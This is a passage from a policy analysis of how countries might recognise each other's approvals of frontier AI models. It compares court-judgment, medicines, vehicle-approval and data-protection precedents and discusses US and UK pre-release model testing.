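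- If the developer can switch the model off, and the damage up to that point is 30, waiting saves 1.5 on average. C should go ahead.
- If C's recognition would lead to the first publication of the weights, and the damage over the following years would be 300, waiting saves 15. C should hold back.

These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured *q* for any AI product. *B* may also be more than the modest commercial benefit assumed here. If a criminal in A can use a model to find security flaws in hospital software, a hospital in C needs the same model to find them first, but can't lawfully use it while C waits.

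Companies emphasize the harm that delay can cause. Elon Musk wrote that the delay of Tesla's driver-assistance system in France "will result in deaths", according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, a summary of a Reuters investigation. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that Tesla's data did not allow any comparison of crash rates. Claims about the harm from delay therefore need evidence, as do claims about the harm from release.

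An appeal can also last longer than a model stays in use. OpenAI was restricting GPT-5.6 in June 2026, and by September it had released GPT-6 Astra. If C had to wait for a two-year appeal to finish, it would be recognising approvals of models that hardly anyone still used.

Waiting for an appeal to end doesn't give C better evidence either. A court reviewing A's decision will generally look at the material A had when it decided. If the case ends in its third year, C receives a final decision based on tests from the first year, and attackers will have learned a good deal since then. The useful new evidence in the meantime comes from A's market, mainly from incidents among A's users. C therefore has a good reason to watch A for a few months, but those months have no particular connection with A's appeal period.

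### Court judgments

Courts have long dealt with a similar problem. Someone wins a lawsuit in A and the loser appeals, but the loser's property is in C. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) covers this situation in Article 4 of its *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), which entered into force on 1 September 2023.

A court in C must recognise the judgment unless the convention gives a ground for refusal, and it may not review the merits. The judgment must have effect in A. To enforce it, the winner must also produce documents proving that it is enforceable in A. The judgment does not have to be final, but if it is under review in A, or the time for seeking ordinary review has not expired, the court in C may postpone or refuse recognition. After a refusal, the winner can apply again.

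During an appeal, C's court can recognise the judgment, wait, or refuse it for now, and Article 4 gives no criteria for choosing among these. That much discretion would be risky in a scheme for AI approvals, because a government could postpone recognising every foreign approval until its own developer had caught up. The drafters of an AI treaty should probably list the permissible grounds for postponement, such as an appeal that challenges the safety evidence or a release that nobody could undo.

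Two other provisions would be useful to them. Under Article 3, an interim measure of protection does not count as a judgment, so no court has to recognise an order that only preserves the existing situation until the final decision. A provisional approval is similar because another body has yet to decide the matter. Article 9 lets a court recognise one part of a judgment if that part can stand alone. If A has approved both hosted access and publication of the weights, C could recognise the first part now and postpone the second.

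The convention excludes administrative matters, so it would not apply to an authority's approval of a model. It also deals mostly with decisions whose effects are easier to reverse. If C's court enforces a judgment for money and A's court later overturns it, the winner can usually pay the money back.

### Medicines

The UK's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), is willing to start from a foreign regulator's conclusion before an approval takes effect. Since January 2024, its *International Recognition Procedure* has allowed a company to base a UK application on an approval from Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States or the European Union and its close neighbours.

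In the EU, a scientific committee called the CHMP gives an opinion on a new medicine, and the European Commission then makes the formal decision. The MHRA counts a positive opinion as an authorisation, and the supplementary information to its *International Recognition Procedure* confirms that applicants do not need to wait for the Commission. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that the MHRA's first approval under the procedure relied on a positive opinion of 25 January 2024. This was an easy case because the product was a prefilled syringe of a medicine that had been licensed since 2011.

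The MHRA can accept an opinion because the opinion only makes the application eligible for assessment. The MHRA then makes its own targeted assessment, which takes 60 days for simple applications and 110 for the rest, compared with 150 to 210 for a full national application. It requires all versions of the foreign regulator's assessment reports, and it can still reject the medicine. If major objections remain, the application moves to a slower timetable. The Commission may well have decided before the MHRA does.

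The procedure sorts foreign approvals mainly by the quality of the review behind them. Conditional approvals qualify, but only for the 110-day route. Emergency approvals do not qualify. The foreign regulator must have done a full review itself rather than relied on another regulator's work, so a company cannot pass one assessment from country to country and present it as several. These are the rules as of September 2025; MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* (2026) lists a July 2026 revision that added guidance on scope and timetable extensions.

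The MHRA also guards against outdated evidence. An approval must be less than two years old for the 60-day route and normally less than ten years old for the slower route. An application moves to the slower route if safety data have appeared that the foreign regulator did not assess.

The UK treats favourable and unfavourable findings by foreign regulators differently. A company renewing a UK licence can wait for the foreign regulator to complete its assessment before applying, but it must tell the MHRA without delay if that regulator concludes at any point, even provisionally, that the risks now outweigh the benefits. C could do the same with frontier models, beginning work when a draft opinion favours a model and treating a draft opinion against it as an urgent warning.

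When the MHRA recognises a conditional approval, the commitments that the company gave the foreign regulator also apply in the UK unless the MHRA decides otherwise. After that the two licences are independent, so the UK licence does not automatically end if the foreign regulator withdraws its approval. However, a company that loses an approval over safety has to report this at the earliest opportunity.

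All of this depends on the MHRA's access to the complete, unredacted file, which the classified American reviews of frontier models would not provide.

### A provisional approval for an AI driver

The best real example of early recognition for an AI product comes from cars. Article 39 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) covers new technology that does not fit the existing technical rules. The manufacturer must explain why it does not fit, describe the risks, and present test results proving that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. A national authority can then grant an EU-wide approval, but only if the Commission authorises it after a vote by the member states.

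While the Commission is deciding, the national authority may grant a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country, and the certificate must show this in its heading. Other member states don't have to accept the provisional approval, but they may do so on their own territory if they inform the first authority in writing.

Tesla used this route for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which it has since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it on 10 April 2026 after more than eighteen months of testing. Ford had already used Article 39 for hands-free driving on motorways.

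RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. After the approval, RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". This is reassuring about frequent problems but weak evidence about fatal crashes, which are so rare in western Europe that most systems would drive 24 million kilometres without one.

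The reviewers' independence is disputed. According to The News International, emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla pressed RDW to start testing quickly and contested a €365,000 bill, and that RDW then proposed a less thorough review. RDW replied that it evaluates all manufacturers objectively and independently.

Other countries then joined at different times:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
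|---|---|
| 10 April | RDW grants the provisional approval |
| May | Lithuania accepts it; the EU committee discusses it for the first time |
| By September | Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia accept it |
| By 3 November | The Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia and Latvia accept it |
| 3 November | RDW approves a changed version with stricter speed settings |
| 10 November | Finland accepts it |
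| 19 November | Italy accepts it |

All eleven foreign authorities acted at the provisional stage. The EU committee had still not voted on 1 December, when the road-safety group ETSC published its *Q&A* (2026), which mentioned 15 December as a possible date. Approval needs votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, together holding at least 65% of the EU's population. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), on a French site for Tesla owners, lists the twelve countries and puts their share of the population at 28.6%. EVwire names the same first six.

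The Next Web (2026) reported in April that Tesla was counting on Germany, France and Italy to recognise the approval within four to eight weeks. Italy took almost 32 weeks, and the other two had not done so by the end of November. Germany was in effect waiting for the joint decision rather than simply reluctant. Stan (2026) reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that the country's transport minister had backed a fast EU-wide approval in October.

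Countries also differed in how much they checked. Slovenia did not test the system, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), studied the Dutch file for months and discussed it with RDW and Tesla. The agency looked at slippery roads, overtaking on bends, and how quickly a driver could get their hands back on a moving steering wheel. The twelve approvals therefore involved one full review and varying amounts of checking, so it would be a mistake to count them as twelve independent judgments.

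Finland is also the clearest example of what waiting can achieve. The April version of the system let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the detected limit. Vimal's *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla’s self-driving software* (2026) reported that the Swedish Transport Administration asked the EU committee that month to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026) reported similar scepticism from Finland, Denmark and Norway. Traficom warned in June that Tesla or RDW might still have to change something.

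The version that RDW approved on 3 November caps the margin at 10% and clears the driver's speed settings at every restart (Tesla Mag, *La Finlande autorise le FSD de Tesla*, 2026). Finland accepted the system on 10 November (EconoTimes, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*, 2026). Lithuania had admitted the old version in May.

Finland got a more cautious product by waiting seven months, and it gave up little, because fewer than 9,000 Finnish cars could use the system. But it did not wait for a final decision. Its agency approved the system once Tesla had met its main objections, and wanted drivers to get used to it before the worst of the winter, as its senior expert told Reuters (quoted in Fakti's *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving*). Finland could still vote against the system in the EU committee.

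The countries that recognized the approval early may not have lost much either. Tesla updates its cars remotely, so it can presumably send the stricter settings to Lithuania too. If the problem had been a badly designed steering column, Lithuania would have had to recall the cars for repair.

Fakti writes that the national approvals could become invalid if the Commission refuses, but the rules are more complicated. Under the regulation as the EU adopted it in 2018, the provisional approval ends six months after the refusal, and cars built under it before then can still go on sale in any country that accepted it. The drafters were evidently thinking of unsold cars. Article 39 has no rule on whether a manufacturer must switch off software in cars already on the road, which is the more important question for an AI product. A recognition scheme for frontier models would need such a rule.

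### When the model changes after approval

A car's design stays fairly stable between approvals, but a developer may update a frontier model many times during an appeal. If an approval takes three months to become final and the developer ships a new version every month, each version will be three updates old by the time its approval is final. A strict rule that recognition must wait for a final decision would then either forbid updates or give legal certainty to a product no longer on sale.

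Two versions of a product can share a name without being the same. RDW says that the American and European versions of Full Self-Driving use different software and cannot be compared one to one. For medicines, the MHRA defines "the same product" by its ingredients, their quantities and its pharmaceutical form. Applying that test literally to models would be too strict, because every change to the weights would create a new product and require a new approval. But C still needs a way to decide which changes matter.

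*Certified Safe* offers a structure that could help, although it is meant for a single national regulator. It adapts the American procedure for certifying aircraft types. The regulator and the developer draw up a list of requirements during training, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with the conditions for legal release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

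With a list like this, the authority can identify which requirements an update might affect and have the developer repeat the experiments for those requirements, without reopening the whole decision. New training on biology papers, for example, would reopen the requirement on biological weapons but not the one on privacy. This assumes that people can predict what an update will affect. *Certified Safe* warns that new abilities sometimes appear suddenly and unpredictably, so a short set of broad tests should probably accompany every substantial round of training.

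Some changes should reopen the decision even if the weights stay the same:

- **More tools or more autonomy.** A's finding covers only the tools that its testers gave the model.
- **Weaker safeguards.** If A approved the model because it refuses certain requests or because the developer monitors accounts, removing either protection removes part of the basis for the approval.
- **A wider release.** Moving from a hundred selected companies to the public changes who can misuse the model. Publishing the weights changes what anyone can do about it.
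- **New knowledge.** Someone may find an easy way round the safeguards, or a better testing method may reveal an ability that A's testers missed. The model has not changed, but A's finding about it is no longer reliable.

Bug fixes and interface changes need only a notice to the authority. Developers should release urgent repairs to safeguards first and have them reviewed afterwards, because waiting for approval would leave a known weakness unfixed.

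Small changes can add up. Suppose an update needs a new review if it raises a model's score on a hacking test by more than two percentage points. The approved version scores 10%, and each of the next eight updates adds 1.5 points. None of them triggers a review, yet the model now scores 22%. The authority should therefore compare each update with the version it last reviewed.

C also has to decide whether A's approval of an update carries over automatically. Traficom's treatment of Tesla is a sensible starting point. Traficom does not require a new inspection when a car receives the system by software update, because the approving authority has already assessed that combination of car and system. Owners who have lowered the suspension or fitted unusual tyres may still need one. Similarly, C could accept A's approval of a routine update to the developer's own model, but do its own assessment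 of a version that a local company has retrained or connected to new tools.

### An answer for each stage

Hosted access is mostly reversible and publication of weights is not, so C needs a different rule for each.

| Stage of A's decision | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Draft opinion | Start checking A's evidence, but allow nothing yet | No |
| Provisional approval | C may accept it, with a limit on users and frequent reports | No |
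| Approval with conditions | Accept if somebody can enforce the conditions in C | Only if no condition requires control after release |
| In effect, appeal still possible | Accept, unless the appeal challenges the safety evidence | Wait, or carry out a full review at home |
| Final | Accept if the evidence and the version are current | Accept if the evidence is recent and covers the model without its safeguards |

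Acceptance of provisional approvals should stay voluntary, as it is under Article 39. If C had to accept them, A could put a model on C's market before the body that confirms approvals had looked at it, and the quickest authority would gain the most influence. If that body refuses to confirm an approval, C's acceptance should lapse on a fixed date after the refusal, and the developer should have to switch off access.

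Approval conditions are rarely compatible with publishing a model's weights, because once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor accounts, limit who uses the model or repair a safeguard. An approval that depends on any of these measures should count as approval of hosted access only.

The rules for weights have to apply in A as well. The members of a scheme could agree that no approval permits publication of the weights until the time for appeal has passed. If the weights are already public, C can treat the model much like a hosted one.

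Even for a release of model weights, the end of the appeal period is a poor measure of safety. By then a court can no longer overturn A's decision, but the larger risk remains that A's testers missed something. If the developer first offers the model as a hosted service for six months, that would reduce this risk more, because C could see how people misuse the model while the developer can still turn it off.

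## One model under review in several jurisdictions at once

When two countries review the same model at the same time, lawyers call the reviews parallel proceedings. If country A approves the model while country B is still reviewing it, B's authority needs a rule on whether to stop, wait or carry on. Courts have long had similar rules for when another court is already dealing with the same dispute, known as *lis pendens* (Latin for a pending lawsuit). There are at least five ways to write such a rule for model reviews, and all of them depend on what counts as the same matter.

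### When two reviews concern the same matter

Two reviews of a frontier model concern the same matter if they cover the same version of the model, the same risks and the same intended release. If any of these differs, jurisdiction A's decision does not resolve everything under review in jurisdiction B, and B would be wrong to drop its review.

Reviewers in different jurisdictions can easily end up with different versions of a model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for selected American organisations. That month it gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. An American and a European reviewer could both have reported on "Mythos" that autumn without examining the same model. A developer may also have several variants in its laboratory. Campus Technology's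 *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions that companies reportedly persuaded the White House to let them continue A/B testing (comparing two variants) during development.

The American review is mainly about cybersecurity. If B is examining whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, the two reviews may share no findings, and B should continue its own whatever A decides. Often B won't know whether the two reviews cover the same risks, because the American testing framework is unpublished. According to Campus Technology, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft, so B might be in the awkward position of having to ask the developer what the American authority had tested.

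The events of June 2026 show how much the intended release matters. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Anthropic had launched two closely related models. Fable 5 was for everyone and had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The US government restricted both on 12 June. Two weeks later it allowed Mythos 5 back for a similar small group, in a letter that did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day.

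For four days, then, the government had cleared the model with fewer safeguards but not the one with more. That is reasonable if officials considered who would use each model. But a foreign authority reviewing Fable for general sale would have learned very little from the clearance of Mythos for a vetted group. The reverse inference is safer, because a finding that a model is safe enough for the public will usually cover a small vetted group too, as long as the safeguards stay the same.

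Reviews can also overlap only partly, and the EU's rules for civil courts allow for this. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012* (2012), known as the Brussels I Recast, a court must suspend its case if the same dispute between the same parties reached a court in another member state first. If the two cases are only related, so that separate judgments might be irreconcilable, the later court may suspend its case but does not have to. An AI scheme could divide the work more finely. If A is testing for hacking, and B for hacking and biological weapons, B could pause its hacking tests and continue its biological weapons tests.

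The drafters would be wise to define sameness narrowly, because courts have sometimes read it broadly. In one case, a buyer asked an Italian court to rule that a contract had ended, and the seller asked an Austrian court to order payment of its invoices. The Austrian judges treated the two claims as the same dispute. That makes sense for two claims about one business relationship, but if authorities defined sameness as broadly, A's review of hacking risks could suspend B's review of biological risks because both concern "the safety of the model".

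Courts also have a stronger reason to avoid parallel cases than authorities do. If two courts disagreed about whether a buyer owed money, the parties could not obey both judgments. If two authorities disagree about a model, it can be sold in one country and not in the other. The main reasons to avoid a second review for approval are the cost and the delay. Publishing the weights is different, because if one country permits it, people everywhere can obtain the model.

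### The first authority decides and the others wait

The simplest rule gives the case to the authority that received it first. Article 29 of the Brussels I Recast applies this rule to courts. The later court must suspend its case even if no party asks it to. Once the first court has established that it has jurisdiction (the legal power to hear the case), the later court must give up its own. Under Article 32, a court counts as having received a case on the day the claimant lodges the opening document, provided the claimant then takes the steps required to notify the other side.

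Under such a rule, B would pause its review as soon as it learned of an earlier application in A, and close its file once A had confirmed that the application was in order. One authority would do all the work, and officials would not have to negotiate over which one. An AI scheme would need its own version of Article 32. It should probably treat an application as made only when the authority has a complete file and access to the model, so that a developer could not reserve its preferred authority by sending just a covering letter.

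The rule's main weakness is that a slow first court can block all the others. The best-known example is the European Court of Justice's *Gasser* (2003). Gasser, an Austrian company, had sold children's clothing for several years to MISAT, a company in Rome. MISAT sued first, in Rome on 19 April 2000, seeking a ruling that the contract had ended and that MISAT had not broken it. Gasser sued in Austria on 4 December for its unpaid invoices, and pointed out that every invoice named the local Austrian court as the place for disputes. The Austrian court suspended the case anyway. Gasser appealed, and the appeal judges in Innsbruck asked the European court whether an Austrian court had to wait for the court in Rome.

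The Austrian court had to wait for the Italian court, even if the parties had agreed that only the Austrian court should hear their disputes. Three years after Gasser sued for payment in Austria, the European Court of Justice held that an exception for countries with excessively slow courts would go against the letter, spirit and aim of the convention then in force. Baatz (2004) notes that the court reached this result on the basis that Italian proceedings did, on average, take excessively long.

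Patent lawyers call the tactical use of this rule a torpedo. A company that expects a patent infringement suit first asks a slow court to declare that it has not infringed the patent. The court that later receives the infringement claim must wait. Véron, in *ECJ Restores Torpedo Power*, warned that the judgment could revive Italian and Belgian torpedoes.

A torpedo would suit a developer whose model is already on the market, which is the normal position in the EU, where the Commission can intervene only after release. The developer could request a review from a slow authority, and a stricter one elsewhere would then have to suspend its investigation while sales continued. A developer that needs approval before it can sell would gain nothing from the delay. But if outsiders can start proceedings too, a rival could hold up that developer's approval everywhere by lodging a complaint in a slow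 country.

The EU fixed part of this problem when it rewrote its rules in 2012. Under Article 31(2), the court the parties chose takes priority, and any other court must wait until the chosen court declares that it has no jurisdiction under the agreement. An AI treaty could likewise name the competent authority in advance, such as the one where the developer is headquartered.

Article 33 has a softer rule for cases that began outside the EU. An EU court may suspend its case if it expects the foreign court to give a judgment that the EU court could recognise, and if a pause is necessary for the proper administration of justice. It can resume whenever the foreign court seems unlikely to finish within a reasonable time. This looks like a much better model for AI than Article 29, because B would wait only while waiting was likely to help.

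B can estimate whether pausing its review until A decides would save time. Let *m* be the number of months B still needs to finish its own review, *a* the number of months until A decides, and *r* the probability that B will be able to use A's decision. If B continues, it finishes in *m* months. If it pauses, it waits *a* months and then still has to do its own work with probability 1 − *r*, so it takes *a* + (1 − *r*) × *m* months on average. Pausing is quicker on average only if *a* is less than *r* × *m*. If B has four months of work left and a 75% chance of being able to use A's decision, then on this measure it should pause only if it expects A to decide within three months. The estimate leaves out the staff work B saves by pausing and the chance that B would have found something A missed.

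EU competition law also leaves the choice to the later authority. Under Article 13 of Regulation 1/2003, if one member state's competition authority is already dealing with an agreement or practice, the others may suspend their proceedings or reject a complaint about it for that reason alone, but they may also continue. This makes a torpedo much less effective, because a strict authority can ignore it, but the rule saves no work if every authority continues.

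The 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments covers the next stage, when A has already decided and someone asks B to recognise the result. Under Article 7(2), B's court may postpone or refuse recognition if the same parties are already litigating the same subject in B, B's court received the case before A's court did, and the dispute has a close connection with B. The winner can apply again later. The rule lets a court that started first finish its case even if another court decides sooner, but it doesn't oblige either court to stop.

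An AI scheme could usefully copy this. If B had opened its review before A did, and the developer wanted to sell to B's hospitals, B could finish the review even after A had issued an approval. If B had opened its review later, it would have no such protection, though a later start seems a poor reason to discard a half-finished review that has already found something.

### The others send the developer to a common procedure

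Article 17 of the EU's medicines directive (2001/83/EC) applies when a national authority learns that another member state is already examining an application for the same medicine. The authority must decline to assess the application and tell the company to use the common procedure instead. If another member state has already authorised the medicine, Article 18 requires the authority to reject any application made outside the common procedure.

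Article 28 sets out that procedure. The company submits an identical file to every country where it wants to sell, and asks one of them to act as the reference member state, which writes the assessment report. What happens next depends on whether the medicine already has an authorisation:

- If it has one, the reference country prepares or updates its report within 90 days. The other countries are expected to recognise the existing authorisation. Lawyers call this the mutual recognition procedure.
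- If it has none, the reference country writes a draft report within 120 days, and the other countries can influence it before anyone has decided. This is the decentralised procedure.

In both cases the other countries then have 90 days to approve the report, and each issues a national authorisation within the next 30 days. A country that sees a potential serious risk to public health can object. In 2023 the European Commission proposed a replacement for the directive that kept both procedures. The article numbers and time limits given here are from the 2001 directive.

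The law treats a finished review differently from an unfinished one. B can help shape the report until A approves the model, but after that B is being asked to accept a decision A has already made. The method also gives every authority the same file. If A and B had the same file, B would at least know which version A had tested and for which risks.

No common procedure exists for frontier models, so if B refused an application today because A was already reviewing the model, B would have nowhere to send the developer. Even with a common procedure, B would read A's report instead of running its own tests. That may be good enough for a medicine, since the company's file contains clinical trials that any competent reader can check. Relying on a report is less adequate for a frontier model, because the authority's own testers often produce the most important evidence by attacking the model. The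 company also chooses the reference country, which gives it some influence over who writes the report.

### A lead authority reviews for everyone

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, determines which authority leads. A company that handles personal data across several member states deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main EU establishment. This lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

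The company goes through one investigation and gets one decision, and the other countries have a say before that decision rather than only being able to accept or reject it afterward. A company can't change which country leads the review by manipulating its filing, but it can influence this by choosing where to put its headquarters.

The drawback is that everyone depends on the speed of one office. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the biggest cases. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, campaigners complained about how Facebook and Instagram justified using personal data for targeted advertising. The Irish authority announced its decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. In that time, a frontier model would be superseded several times. Other authorities had objected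 to the Irish drafts, and the board had overruled the Irish authority on the main legal question.

An authority that sees an urgent need to protect people can adopt provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. Norway's authority did this in 2023 when it temporarily banned Meta's targeted advertising based on people's behaviour, and the board later extended the ban across the European Economic Area. In 2025 the EU also adopted time limits for cross-border investigations, normally 15 months, which is an improvement but still far too slow for frontier models. A similar system for AI would need a limit of weeks, after which the other authorities could take over.

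The EU already has something close to a lead authority for general-purpose models, because the AI Act gives the Commission rather than the member states the power to supervise their developers. France and Germany are therefore unlikely to run rival reviews under that part of the Act. Countries on different continents would find it much harder to agree on a lead. If the lead went to the country where the developer has its headquarters, the United States would lead on most frontier models. Other countries would then rely on a government that keeps its tests secret and has a strong interest in its own companies' success. They might accept that if they received a draft with the evidence and could object to it, but the American review currently offers neither.

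### Joint review with separate decisions

Authorities can also share the work of a review while each makes its own decision. The best-known example is Project Orbis, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started in 2019 for cancer medicines. A company submits its application to several countries at about the same time. The regulators exchange their assessments and discuss problems in joint meetings, and each then decides under its own law. In the first review, the United States, Australia and Canada approved a combination of two drugs for a cancer of the womb at the same time in September 2019. Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have since joined.

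Orbis has different tracks depending on when a partner receives the application. If the partner receives it within about a month of the FDA, the two can review it together from the start. If the company applies to the partner later, the partner joins the review partway through. If the FDA has already finished, the partner receives its completed assessment. In the example, B would have joined late and C would get the completed assessment, and each would still make its own decision.

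This arrangement catches more mistakes than a single review, because A learns of B's findings in time to act on them. But the reviewers may influence each other too much. In Orbis, the FDA has far more staff than most of its partners, and a small authority may hesitate to contradict it. If B reads A's conclusions before forming its own, its review is a weaker check on A's. AI authorities could reduce this influence by recording their own test results before they look at anyone else's.

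In April 2024, the British AI institute, AISI, announced that it and its American counterpart had agreed to test advanced models jointly, share access to models, and exchange research and staff. Later that year, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development. Each institute ran its own tests and the two compared results, so neither had to rely on the other's measurements alone.

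The 2024 tests show that two governments could share evidence on the same unreleased model. Neither institute could approve or block a release, so the tests don't show what would have happened if one had wanted to stop a release and the other had not. The report on Sonnet also came out about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, so outsiders could not have used it to make decisions before the release.

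### Independent reviews

If there is no rule, each authority continues its own review. This is broadly the situation for frontier AI. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports, for example, that Microsoft agreed to have its models tested by both the American and the British institutes. It also plans to work with each of them on research. Neither institute is required to wait for the other or to adopt its findings.

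The benefit is that no authority can block another, so a torpedo is useless and a slow authority delays only its own market. B can also look for the risks that concern it most. The drawback is that the developer has to deal with several sets of testers, and expert staff repeat each other's work. The authorities may also impose incompatible conditions. For example, A might require the developer to keep records of what customers do with the model, while B forbids it on privacy grounds.

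Independence also requires access to the model, and in September 2026 the British institute learned that its access wasn't guaranteed. Politico reported, in a story summarised by Mint, that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard republished as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

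The two companies' conduct is harder to interpret than some headlines suggested. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, but the institute's director said the company had told them that no other organisation outside the United States had access to it (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Withholding the model from all foreign organisations would be consistent with the request, but The Next Web reported that Anthropic had not explained its decision, and the company may have acted before it received any request.

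OpenAI, which did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, declined to comment on the request. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the British tests may also have come before the request and are not evidence that OpenAI defied the White House.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to review the models and secure US systems before the companies shared them with partners, and said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British minister had told the House of Lords in June that the institute had received both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Both statements can be true if American officials saw those models first and the institute still received them before the launch.

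There is a reasonable argument for the American position. Every additional organisation that holds an unreleased model is another place from which someone could steal it. If the model can find unknown flaws in government software, it makes sense to repair the software before more people have the model. But the software in British hospitals and ministries has flaws too, and the same argument would give every country a reason to go first.

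The order of testing also affects how much a second review can achieve. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in 2025 government testers received Anthropic's models at several stages of development, along with early versions of the safeguards. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. A tester who starts after launch can still find a weakness, but customers will already be using the model.

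The White House request resembled the rule that the first authority goes ahead while the others wait. But a court that waits under Article 29 eventually gets a judgment it can recognise, whereas the British institute would have waited for a classified review and received nothing it could use. The United States would have had the priority of a lead authority with no duty to show its partners a draft. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models.

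The dispute seems to have ended quickly. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position, so developers could give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the White House (Reuters, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

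His caution seems justified. The confirmation came from the British side, and no text of any agreement appears to have been published. In 2024 the two institutes had a signed agreement to share access to models, but it did not prevent the dispute two years later. A recognition scheme that relies on independent reviews should therefore require its members to let developers give a model to another member's authority. Where secrecy is a real concern, the second authority could test the model on the developer's premises.

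### Countries A, B and C under each method

Suppose the developer applied in A on 1 March and in B on 1 May, and A is ready to approve hosted access on 15 June. If B is allowed to test the model, its testers discover on 12 June that users can get round the safeguards by splitting a hacking request into harmless-looking pieces. A's testers have missed this. The developer has not applied in C. Suppose all three countries belong to the scheme and accept whatever decision its procedure produces, and that the common procedure has the same time limits as the one for medicines.

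| Method | Country A | Country B | Country C | The flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First authority decides | On sale from 15 June | Stops on 1 May and later accepts A's approval | Can accept A's approval | Nobody finds it |
| Common procedure | On sale from 15 June | Refuses the application on 1 May, then works from A's report; answer by about 11 January | Can join the procedure with B | B or C may notice a gap in A's report |
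| Lead authority, with A as lead | On sale from 13 July at the earliest | Same date as A | Same date as A | B or C may notice a gap in A's draft |
| Joint review, separate decisions | Decides with B's finding in hand | Decides for itself | Decides if the developer applies, using the shared file | A and B both know before release |
| Independent reviews | On sale from 15 June | Finishes its review and decides for itself | Starts from nothing if the developer applies | B knows; A knows only if B tells it |

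A's customers get the model on 15 June under three of the methods. With a lead authority, they wait at least four more weeks so that the other countries have time to object. With a joint review, the date depends on what A does about the flaw. A might delay its approval by a few weeks, or restrict the model to vetted customers, while the developer repairs the safeguard.

The results for B vary most. If the first authority decides, B's market opens soonest, but B has no finding of its own. The common procedure is the slowest for B. If A approves on 15 June, takes the full 90 days to update its report, and B takes the full 90 days to respond, B responds on 12 December and then has 30 more days to issue its own decision. The decentralised route would have been quicker if the developer had applied in both countries at the start.

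C gains most from the methods that save work. It has received no application and may have no institute, but under them it could have the model in June or July by relying on another jurisdiction's review. If every country decides for itself, C has to wait until the developer chooses to apply there. A joint review would at least give C a good file to read.

Suppose instead that the developer had applied in B first. Under the rule that the first authority decides, A would have stopped its review, and B would have found the flaw before the model was on sale anywhere. The same happens if B is the lead authority. Under these methods, whether the review is careful or careless can therefore depend on where the developer applies first or has its head office. The order of the applications matters much less in a joint review, because testers from both A and B work on the model and both authorities see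 the results.

If the developer plans to publish the weights, B's separate decision loses most of its practical value. Under independent reviews, A would permit publication on 15 June, three days after B learned of the flaw, and people in B could download the model that evening. Under a joint review, A would at least know of the flaw but could still permit publication. To protect B, the members would have to agree that no authority may permit publication while another member's review is open. This restriction would need a fixed time limit so that a slow authority could not delay the release for years.

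## How recognition rules can start a race to approval

When one country's approval counts in others, a developer has a reason to apply first to the authority that will approve its model soonest. Authorities that want applications then have a reason to approve models faster than others do. The strength of both incentives depends on the recognition rule.

### Speed, standards, choice of authority and better models

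Debates about AI regulation often run four things together, and a rule that stops one of them may do nothing about the others.

In a race to approval, countries compete on speed. If country A cuts its review from six months to three because country B has just done the same, the two are racing, even if neither has changed the standard a model must meet.

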